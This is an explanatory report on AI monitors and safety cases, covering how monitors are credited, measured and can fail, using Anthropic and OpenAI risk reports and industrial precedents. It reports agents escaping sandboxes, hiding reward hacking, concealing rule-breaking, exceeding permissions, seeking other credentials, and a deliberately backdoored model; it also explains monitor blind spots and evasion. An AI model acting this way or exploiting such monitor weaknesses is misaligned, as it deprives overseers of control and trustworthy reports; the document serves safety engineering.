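# AI monitors that a safety case does not credit: what reliability and testing they need

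## What does it mean for a safety case to leave a monitor uncredited?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long written them, and developers of the most capable AI models have more recently started to. Many of those developers also run AI monitors, which are models or classifiers that read another AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flag or block some of them. A monitor is uncredited when developers run it but claim no risk reduction from it in the safety case, so the conclusion that the system is safe enough is supposed to hold without it.

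A fault in a monitor that the safety case doesn't rely on could still do harm, because a monitor that pauses work and sends alarms changes what software and people do. Well before AI developers did, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries faced the questions of how far such a monitor can change the risk and how much testing that justifies.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and credit

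The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI developers have borrowed the idea. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these three parts for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, such as "this agent cannot delete customer records". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a log of 500 attempted deletions that the permission system refused. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case the reasons for thinking that those 500 attempts cover the ways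 an agent could try to delete records.

The developer bears the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, an early proposal for applying safety cases to AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assumed that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. They also required a safety case to state its scope, meaning the conditions of use under which the argument holds.

Credit is the risk reduction that a safety case claims for a safeguard. If a developer argues that harm is unlikely because a permission system blocks dangerous commands, the permission system has credit, and the conclusion fails if that system does not work. A credited safeguard also has to be maintained. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects an operator to identify everything the safety case requires in practice, including inspection and testing of equipment and any claims about what people will do,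 and to implement all of it on the plant.

The safety case sketch in Buhl and colleagues' paper has a good example of an uncredited monitor. The system description includes an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff, but the safety argument relies instead on the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. If the developer removed the assistant, they would need to correct the description, but the argument would be unaffected.

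Safety cases have since moved from proposals into use. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced them, along with several layers of protection meant to reduce reliance on any one safeguard. It relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour and system-level controls once the model is in wider use. Such reliance is a matter of degree, and only a developer's own risk report can show whether a particular monitor is formally credited.

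### The running example

Suppose a company uses AI agents to write and maintain its software. An agent receives a task, reads the code, runs commands and proposes changes, often for hours without a person watching. The company worries that an agent might damage the live systems its customers use, either by mistake or by deliberately exceeding its instructions.

The company's safety case credits two safeguards. Access restrictions limit which files, networks and passwords an agent can reach. Human approval requires an engineer to accept any risky change, such as one that alters permissions or deletes data, before it takes effect. The company argues that these two safeguards together keep the risk acceptably low.

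The company then adds an AI monitor, which the safety case does not credit. The monitor reads each agent's reasoning and commands, and when it finds something suspicious, it can pause the job and alert the staff on duty.

### What a monitor reads, when it acts and who receives its flags

Real monitors differ widely in these respects, and one developer may run several kinds at once. OpenAI described its own monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's coverage, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, describes four layers, each more thorough and more expensive than the one before.

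| Layer | What it reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes (small classifiers) | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | Transcripts from across the agent's work; it can also run code in isolation to check evidence | Serious cases go to layer 3, or straight to staff where a workload has no layer 3 |
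| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, compared with the conversation | The investigator decides whether to alert a person |

When a monitor checks matters as much as what it reads. A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens, so it can prevent even instantaneous harm, but it delays every action and stops some legitimate ones. A reviewing monitor checks actions afterwards. OpenAI's layer 1 is a reviewing monitor. For internal coding work, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, in a separate disclosure about its internal coding agents, OpenAI treated checks before actions as something that faster monitoring might eventually allow. Later review can still prevent harm that takes hours to unfold, but when a deletion command finishes in a second,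 it can only limit what follows.

Someone also has to receive the monitor's flags. Inside OpenAI, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work. For outside customers, where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also route alerts to their own security teams, but flagged cases from outside customers do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. The same detector could therefore be a strong safeguard in one setting and a weak one in another, depending on who receives its flags.

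The monitor in the running example is a reviewing monitor with power to pause. It checks after each turn and alerts whichever engineer is on duty.

### Measuring a monitor

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. If the company plants 100 harmful jobs among its agents' work and the monitor flags 90, the detection rate is 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 50 of 10,000 harmless jobs, the false alarm rate is 0.5%. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular alarm is genuine, because that also depends on how rare harmful jobs are. On a day with 10,000 harmless jobs and one harmful job, the engineer on duty can expect about 50 false alarms and at most one true one.

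A developer can usually detect more problems by lowering the threshold for a flag, but this also produces more false alarms. OpenAI tuned its activation probes this way to catch as many possible problems as they can, since a later layer rechecks whatever they flag.

In safety engineering, a demand is an event that a safeguard must handle to prevent harm. Suppose the agents propose 300 risky changes in a year, three of which would wipe customer data if they took effect. The approving engineers make 300 decisions but face three demands. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when a demand occurs. If the engineers wrongly accept one in every 20 harmful changes, their probability of failure on demand is 0.05.

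A monitor's probability of failure on demand is usually higher than its detection rate suggests. In the earlier example of 100 planted jobs, the monitor flags 90, but in ten of those the pause comes after the damage. It has therefore failed on 20 of 100 demands, a probability of 0.2, although it missed only ten jobs. Slow staff, a pause command that does not work or an alert sent to an unread inbox would raise the figure further.

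### Why a developer might withhold credit

The simplest reason to leave a monitor uncredited is a lack of evidence that it works. Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is rare, so a monitor has few real cases to catch. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months without a single alert at the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. The lack of highest-severity alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed the worst cases. OpenAI added that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees can only report what they notice.

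Developers can create demands on a monitor by replaying old incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour past its strengthened monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. That is a good result, but it comes from one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it strengthened the system. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that no independent party has published a check of the reconstruction. It also notes that the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI did not have these monitors switched on. A detection rate measured elsewhere does not apply to work that isn't monitored.

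Larger test sets help, but slowly. A monitor that succeeds on all of 30 independent test demands could still have a probability of failure on demand of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Invented demands also differ from real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot test a model in every situation, and that a test which looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The random 5% sample of unflagged activity partly remedies this by giving an estimate of what the probes miss. If the later layers found two harmful cases in that sample, the developer could infer about 40 in all the unflagged activity, provided that those layers reliably detect harmful cases.

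A second worry is that safeguards may not fail independently. If two safeguards each fail on one demand in ten, both will fail together on one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but on one in ten if a single cause lies behind all the failures. In that case, which engineers call common-cause failure, the second safeguard adds nothing. In the running example, the engineer who approves a change may rely on the agent's own summary of it, while the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that gives a false account of its work in both places could defeat both safeguards. This concern is realistic, since NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. OpenAI's layer 3 has some protection because the agent did not write the network logs, but monitors that read only the agent's words have less.

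Test results for a monitor go out of date when the monitor or the agent changes. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on models belonging to another company, which may update them without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes. A change in the agent could also make a monitor much less useful, even if the monitor's code stays the same. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI on a decline in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour in its GPT-6 Astra model. If the decline continued in later models, the company expected soon to have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems.

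Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases around deployment, whereas established practice is to maintain the case from a system's design to its retirement. If a safety case credited a monitor, developers following that practice would have to revisit the argument after each significant update to the monitor or the agent, so a team that wants to adjust its monitor every week has an obvious motive not to credit it.

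The last reason is caution, since engineers often leave a helpful feature out of a calculation so that any error falls on the safe side. If access restrictions and human approval are enough by themselves, nobody needs to settle whether the monitor catches 60% or 90% of harmful jobs. This practice is sensible, but the estimate errs on the safe side only if the monitor never adds more risk than it removes and the figures for the other safeguards would be the same without it.

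### Uncredited does not mean without effect

A safety case leaves a monitor uncredited when its argument does not rely on that monitor. The monitor itself is unchanged and can still pause a job or wake an engineer. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused its most advanced training runs while it strengthened containment. The alert would have had the same consequences under a safety case that gave the monitors no credit.

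A monitor can also have harmful effects by the same means. Pausing a database update midway may leave the records half converted. An engineer used to seeing no alerts may read the next risky change less carefully. Monitoring can also change the monitored model. If a model earns lower training rewards whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off one of its misalignment monitors.

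A safety case can also credit a monitor indirectly, by claiming no risk reduction for it while relying on evidence that depends on the monitor having run. Suppose that over six months the agents in the running example propose 40 harmful changes. The monitor pauses 30 of those jobs before an engineer sees them, and the engineers reject the other ten. The company then writes in its safety case that agents proposed 40 harmful changes and none took effect, and offers this as its main evidence that human approval works. But the engineers reviewed only ten of the changes, and nobody knows how many of the other 30 they would have caught without the monitor.

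## Which AI monitors do developers leave out of their safety arguments?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it states how much each safeguard adds to its confidence. It uses them much like safety cases, to argue from evidence to a conclusion about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic gives all but a few of the monitors in these reports some credit, but it may rely on a monitor in one argument and give it no credit in another.

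Anthropic began the series with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models as of early summer 2025. It published two more reports in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers only Claude Opus 4.6, while the *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as a whole and adds automated research and chemical and biological weapons. In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers. Anthropic published a second general report in August.

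Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic divides it into pathways, such as planting a backdoor in code or copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. For each pathway, it lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates them weak, moderate or strong. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these ratings, so they are more useful for judging which factors matter most than for estimating how much risk each one removes.

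### Full credit: the weapons classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers that read users' messages and the model's replies in real time and block help with chemical or biological weapons. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic could not rule out that its stronger models would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also noted that anyone can find jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's refusals) that work on most AI models that lack such classifiers. The conclusion that the risk is very low therefore depends on the classifiers working.

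Anthropic's safety argument depends on its classifiers, so it tests them heavily. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole subject, and on average more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. It generally runs a dedicated round of this testing before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers. It also sends identical test prompts through different cloud platforms to check that they all block the same content. Some vetted users have exemptions, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company, and for them the argument depends on the vetting instead.

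Anthropic's August report disclosed that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out. The February report, with its low rating, appeared about nine months into that gap, so its argument depended on protection that part of the traffic did not have. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its assessment for the worse. How much danger the gap created depends on who the contractors were and what they asked.

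### Partial credit: reading what internal agents have done

Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily as a coding agent, much like the company in the running example. A separate Claude model reads some of the agents' work afterwards and flags apparent misconduct. Anthropic calls this offline monitoring. At the time of the Opus 4.6 report, the monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and it saw the earlier steps of a job along with the latest one.

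The Opus 4.6 argument has four main claims. Three support the view that the model has no consistent dangerous goals and could not hide such goals from testers. Claim 4 is about what would happen if it misbehaved anyway. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is poor at reasoning without leaving traces in its text and at carrying out long, complicated plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards". Claim 4 depends on the monitoring because these weaknesses keep the risk small only if someone is likely to notice a clumsy attempt at sabotage.

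Anthropic describes its safeguards as "load-bearing" for most pathways, along with its expectations from earlier models and its findings on the model's goals and abilities. But it also calls the safeguards "relatively modest" and doubts that any one of them gives very strong assurance by itself. Besides the offline monitor, the safeguards include reports from employees, human review of code and an automatic reviewer that checks proposed code changes for security holes. Anthropic credits them as a group, so it is hard to tell how much weaker the argument would be without one of the monitors.

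Losing even a modest safeguard could weaken protection considerably. Suppose three safeguards each catch half of all sabotage attempts, and their failures are unrelated. Together they miss one attempt in eight. Without one of them, the other two miss one in four, so twice as many attempts get through.

Anthropic also lists circumstances that would call the argument into question. One is a new model working in a setting where a sabotage pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour. This condition is unusually concrete, although its threshold is a number of people rather than AI monitors.

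The table compares the ratings that Anthropic gave to monitoring and related safeguards in February and April.

| Sabotage pathway | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted tampering with safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate | Weak |
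| Copying model weights to an outside server | Moderate | Weak |
| An unauthorised copy running inside Anthropic | Weak | Weak |

Monitoring is rated weak against deliberately poor work because such work can look like an honest mistake, and a model may not need to write anything down before doing it. For this pathway, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that the model is not inclined to sabotage research.

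Two of the ratings fell between February and April, although Anthropic believed its monitoring had improved in the meantime. The most likely reason is that Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and somewhat better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. A monitor can therefore lose credit without getting worse, because its value depends on what it has to catch. OpenAI's warning about its Astra model, that monitors were becoming less able to detect misbehaviour, is consistent with this.

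In February Anthropic had also rated the model's apparent lack of inclination to cause harm as a strong factor on some pathways, but in April it rated no factor on any pathway above moderate. The weaker factors may hardly matter when an argument has a strong one, but without a strong factor the argument depends on all of them. The Next Web reported that by August Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

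How much a safety argument relies on a monitor also depends on the stage of development. OpenAI relies on monitoring more during training than in wider use, so its argument could depend heavily on a monitor one month and only a little on the same, unchanged monitor a few months later.

### Why the offline monitor gets the credit it does

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic calls offline monitoring a significant layer of defence against threats it can recover from, but considers it unsuitable where harm would be irreversible, because it works after the fact. Staff can remove a backdoor that they find within a few days, but they cannot take back model weights that have been exfiltrated.

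Anthropic credits the monitor because it thinks that the monitor has a high detection rate for most kinds of misconduct by coding agents, that Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit the monitor's weaknesses, and that a model which attempted sabotage would probably do so more than once. Testing can measure the detection rate, but the other two judgements are about the model at least as much as the monitor.

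Anthropic knows of weaknesses in the monitor and has kept the details out of the public report. It treats them as roughly equivalent to a somewhat lower detection rate because it believes Mythos Preview does not know about them. When staff asked the model to guess the system's most important weaknesses, its answers did not include them. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. This is useful outside evidence, but the credit given to the monitor still depends on keeping the known weaknesses secret. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor's protection relies significantly on obscurity and would be weaker against a model that someone had deliberately given the details.

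Anthropic supports its judgement about repeated attempts with a calculation in which a model has *n* good opportunities for sabotage and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then it is only (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), or about 37% when *n* is large. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not make either no attempts or at least two, and that a monitor would usually have more than one chance to catch it.

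The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Anthropic draws. More than half of the remaining 63% is the chance that the model makes no attempts at all. If a model with this value of *p* makes one attempt, the chance that it makes another is about 42%. For a model that makes three attempts on average, that chance is about 84%. The calculation gives an upper limit on the chance of exactly one attempt, but it does not show that a model which tries once will probably try again. A monitor that reads only part of the traffic depends on those further attempts.

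### Little or no credit

Anthropic uses either sandboxes or blocking classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents, but had not evaluated either against the sabotage pathways. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them, because the model had already got past earlier versions during harmless tasks. Anthropic still claimed that they slightly reduce the chance of successful sabotage, discourage reckless actions by a model with no hidden goals, and make sabotage harder to hide from the offline monitor.

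These classifiers resemble the monitor in the running example more closely than anything else in the reports, because they intervene while an agent is working. They can do more to prevent harm than the offline monitor, which only reads what has already happened, but they get less credit, mostly because Anthropic had tested the offline monitor on staged sabotage and had no such results for the blocking classifiers. In February, Anthropic had also said that the monitors on its autonomous agents were neither aimed at the sabotage pathways nor evaluated on them.

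Anthropic does not count another group of monitors as protection against sabotage. These monitors look for specific kinds of misuse, such as bioweapons development, and run on much of the company's internal traffic. The Opus 4.6 report lists them under other measures, with a note that they do not target the kinds of sabotage it discusses. It is less clear whether Anthropic credits the security software on its servers. The company built or bought that software to catch outside attackers and malicious employees, and claims only that it may also limit a misbehaving model.

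A developer can also stop crediting a monitor after trying it. In May 2025 Anthropic described a plan to look for weapons-related jailbreaks offline, with classifiers that could be more accurate than the real-time ones because no user would be waiting for an answer. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this work because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. Anthropic based its case for low risk on the real-time classifiers instead.

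Anthropic leaves even those classifiers out of a neighbouring argument in the same report. It argues that Opus 4.6 is not capable enough to help a well-resourced group develop weapons unlike any that exist today, and the only current safeguard it lists is to keep measuring the model's capabilities. It mentions classifiers as something it might use against this threat in future. But Opus 4.6 already runs behind classifiers because of the threat from known weapons, and they may well block some requests about new ones. The same classifiers get full credit in one argument and none in another, so whether a monitor is credited depends on the argument. A developer who keeps one list of credited monitors for the whole company could easily lose track of this.

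### An argument with no monitor behind it

Anthropic's February case on automated research does not credit any AI monitor. It covers the risk that models might speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power between countries or produce dangerous AI faster than anyone can control it. Anthropic rated the risk very low because Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. The safeguards for this threat included "ongoing monitoring", but this meant measuring what models can do, not having a monitor read their actions.

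The evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited capability was already thin. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would have shown that the model did not match an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought that three months of improvements to the surrounding tools would probably enable the model to replace such a researcher.

METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. This was an objection to the quality of the support, not a finding that the risk was high. According to rud.is, Anthropic was noticeably less confident by August because its best task-based tests no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones.

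METR's objection matters for uncredited monitors because an argument that depends entirely on limited capability has no other support when the capability evidence weakens. Anthropic was running monitors on its internal agents throughout, so it could in principle have relied on them. But it had tested them on sabotage. Before it could credit them with reducing the risk from automated research, it would have to explain what they should detect, since research that is too fast may involve no misconduct for a monitor to flag.

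### Indirect credit: monitors as sources of evidence

Developers test a model's behaviour before release by putting it in staged situations. The results are misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would at work, as a capable model may do. To address this problem for Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly looked at how the model behaved in real jobs during an internal trial. In the April report, Anthropic describes data from this "monitored real pilot internal usage" as a key input to its assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model has dangerous goals or inclinations.

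This gives the offline monitor a second role, as a source of evidence. Anthropic estimates risk by asking how likely the model is to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt is to succeed. As a barrier, the monitor affects only the estimate of success, but its results also affect the estimate of attempts, because the belief that Mythos Preview rarely misbehaves comes partly from what the monitor did and did not flag. Similarly, the company in the running example used six months of monitored work as evidence that human approval was effective.

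One figure in the Mythos Preview report, for example, depends on the detection rate of an offline monitor. Anthropic found that the model sometimes broke rules to get past technical obstacles, and that on rare occasions it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. The monitor found such concealment in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or two in a million, but that figure leaves out any cases it missed. If the monitor catches half of all cases, the true limit is four in a million, and if it catches one in ten, the limit is 20 in a million. Concealment is also the sort of behaviour that a monitor might be expected to miss, though the true rate may still be very low.

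The two roles also create a common-cause failure. Suppose the company in the running example estimates a 1% chance that an agent attempts serious sabotage this year, because its monitor has flagged nothing similar. It also estimates that the monitor would miss one attempt in ten, so it puts the chance of an undetected attempt at 0.1%. If the monitor cannot detect one kind of sabotage, the lack of flags is no evidence that this kind is rare, and the monitor would miss every attempt of that kind. Both estimates are then wrong for the same reason, and multiplying them makes the error worse.

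Anthropic also learns about the model's behaviour from employees and from separate alignment tests. To check the monitors it uses in training and the automated scoring of its behavioural tests, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and they found few important misses. These checks make it less likely that one blind spot would distort the whole argument, although employees and researchers can overlook things too.

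The Opus 4.6 argument depends on monitoring in the same way. Anthropic drew on monitored use in its alignment assessment, and it cited monitoring as one reason to believe that its earlier models had behaved similarly in testing and deployment. Anthropic mentions monitoring as a barrier in only one of the four claims, Claim 4, but a fault in the monitors could also weaken the claims about the model's goals.

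A safety argument that credits an alignment audit but ignores the monitors may leave out the only safeguard that detects a problem. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The team's alignment audit missed the problem, although audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises, but the monitors detected the harmful behaviour. This is only one model, built for the purpose, but it suggests that monitoring can find problems that an audit cannot.

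### Monitors that shape the model

A separate set of monitors checks training episodes for misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. These monitors contribute to the risk argument mainly by providing evidence. Anthropic rated the risk reduction from its training process as moderately strong, and the first reason it gave was that these monitors would probably have revealed the most worrying kinds of misalignment.

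That evidence is only good if the model has not learned to produce whatever the monitors approve. Anthropic therefore does not use the monitors' verdicts as a training signal, and OpenAI takes the same precaution with its misalignment monitors. When a monitor finds a problem, staff build a separate test that reproduces it, then correct the model with training data from a source independent of both, so that the monitor remains a test the model was not trained on. But a technical error gave the software that assigned rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (rounds of training by trial and reward). Training may therefore have affected how openly Mythos Preview reasons in the text that monitors read, though Anthropic does not know how large the effect was.

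Even if a company leaves every monitor out of its safety argument, what the monitors find can still change the model, though more slowly, through further training. During the internal trial of Mythos Preview, staff saw early versions exceed their permissions and make destructive changes to get round obstacles. Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised this behaviour, so what the trial revealed partly shaped the model it finally assessed.

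The table shows whether Anthropic's safety arguments credit its monitors. In the last column, a monitor gets indirect credit if it supplies evidence or helps another safeguard.

| Monitor | Stated role | Stated weight | Indirect credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time weapons classifiers | Block help with chemical and biological weapons | Essential for known weapons; none for new kinds | None identified |
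| Offline search for weapons-related jailbreaks | Find jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them | De-emphasised by February 2026 | None identified |
| Offline monitoring of internal agents | Detect sabotage after the fact | Weak or moderate, depending on the pathway | Evidence that the model rarely misbehaves |
| Automatic review of code changes | Flag bugs and security holes | Part of a moderate rating for backdoors | None identified |
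| Blocking classifiers on autonomous agents | Stop risky actions | Slight; not evaluated against the sabotage pathways | Make sabotage easier for the offline monitor to detect |
| Misuse monitors on internal traffic | Detect work on bioweapons and similar misuse | None for sabotage | None identified |
| Training monitors | Detect reward hacking and other misconduct | First-listed reason for a moderately strong rating of the training process | Findings that lead to changes in training |

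## How can an uncredited monitor start or worsen a harmful sequence?

Even when a developer's safety case does not depend on a monitor working, the developer still needs the monitor not to cause harm when it malfunctions. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with a reactor's instruments and automatic controls. In September 1977, a control system meant to protect the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio started a harmful sequence when it tripped without cause and closed a valve in the line feeding water to the steam generators. The water level in one generator fell, and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open.

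### Two meanings of "precursor"

Engineers use "precursor" both for a fault that starts a sequence which could end in harm and for an observed event that warns of such a sequence. The false trip at Davis-Besse was a precursor in the first sense, and the whole event, from the false trip to the stuck valve, was one in the second. A relief valve also stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later, and that time the reactor core partly melted.

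The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how reviewers read the event reports that nuclear plants must file and screen out about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts estimate how close the plant came to core damage. If an event such as a sudden shutdown started a sequence, they calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given everything that had already gone wrong. If the plant only found broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

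An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The result for the 1977 Davis-Besse event was one in a thousand. Since 1988 the threshold has excluded shutdowns in which all safety equipment stayed available, because most of these carry little risk, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* notes.

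An AI monitor can be a precursor in the first sense if it wrongly stops a job. It can also record precursors in the second sense, such as an agent's failed attempt to use a password it should not have.

### A false stop that leaves work half done

Suppose an agent in the running example is converting customer records to a new format. It has converted half of them when the monitor mistakes its commands for tampering and pauses the job. The live systems now hold records in two formats, and somebody has to repair them. The repair may involve riskier changes than the original job did, so the false stop gives human approvers more to check. If the repair needs permissions that the agent did not have, there may also be pressure to loosen the access restrictions.

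A monitor has many chances to make this mistake during a long job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. If each action independently had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a job with 500 actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one false block.

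Anthropic tried to limit the disruption from false blocks. The classifier gives the agent a reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying a legitimate step that the classifier misclassifies could reach three within a minute.

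The agent's reaction to a block can also do damage. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching for other access tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which the classifier stopped. Neither obstacle came from a monitor, but a monitor that wrongly blocks the obvious way to do a legitimate task gives the agent the same problem. A monitor that reviews work only afterwards would detect the workaround too late to stop it.

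In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run the same tasks with and without deliberate faults, such as tools that time out, and divide the success rate with faults by the rate without them. A developer could adapt this measure by making the monitor wrongly block some actions, to see how often the agent still finishes. Someone would also have to inspect the files and databases, because the ratio would not show what state the agent left behind when it failed.

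### An intervention that does the harm itself

A false stop becomes dangerous through what follows it, but some automatic responses do harm immediately. Suppose the company let its monitor cancel passwords, and the monitor wrongly flagged one as leaked by an agent. If the live payment system used the same password, customers could no longer pay. Neither credited safeguard would help, because both control only what agents do, and nobody approves the monitor's actions.

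Something similar happened at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Its bot-detection system scores how likely each visitor is to be human, and customers can set rules that block visitors with low scores. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a data file that the detector used. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a collection of incident summaries, reports that on Cloudflare's older software every visitor then received a score of zero, so customers' blocking rules, working as written, turned away genuine visitors.

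This risk depends mostly on what the monitor is allowed to do. When a subagent (an agent given a task by another agent) hands back its results, Anthropic's classifier reviews the subagent's work. If it finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning but does not discard the work. A false warning therefore wastes some effort, but doesn't lose the hours of work that a mistaken deletion could. The monitor in the running example can only pause jobs and send alerts, so it would do harm mostly by pausing a job at a bad moment.

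### Delay and the use of shared resources

A monitor can weaken a credited safeguard even if all its verdicts are correct. Suppose the company runs its monitor on the same servers as the software that checks agents' permissions. After a burst of activity, the monitor uses most of the processing power to work through a large backlog, and permission checks slow from a tenth of a second to 30 seconds. The agents' tools time out after ten seconds, before the checks finish.

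What happens next depends on how the developers chose to treat an unanswered permission check. If the software treats it as a refusal ("fail closed"), the agents stop, perhaps in the middle of their work. If the software treats it as consent ("fail open"), the agents have no access restrictions until the backlog clears.

Software that only observes a system can use enough capacity to slow it down. During an outage at Cloudflare, responses slowed considerably because debugging and observability systems were using large amounts of processing power (Cloudflare, 2025). These systems automatically add diagnostic information to unexpected errors, so they used the most processing power when the network had the least to spare. An AI monitor that examines suspicious activity more thoroughly than routine activity would also tend to use the most processing power during an incident.

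Restarting a failed monitor can cause a surge too. In June 2025 Google added a policy with blank fields to the data used by Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services against quotas. The software could not handle the blanks, so it crashed and restarted repeatedly around the world. In some of the larger regions, the restarts overloaded the database it relied on, according to the incident report that Ventrata reproduced on its status page. Google had released the faulty code region by region as a precaution, but the part that failed never ran during the rollout because only a new kind of policy would trigger it, according to Google's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). If the company's monitor and its permission checker shared a database, restarting the monitor after a crash could overload that database and make the checker fail too.

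### Shared parts that fail together

If one cause disables both a monitor and a credited safeguard, only the loss of the safeguard undermines the safety case, because the case never relied on the monitor. A shared cause of failure is therefore most worrying when adding the monitor introduced it or gave an existing shared component a new way to fail.

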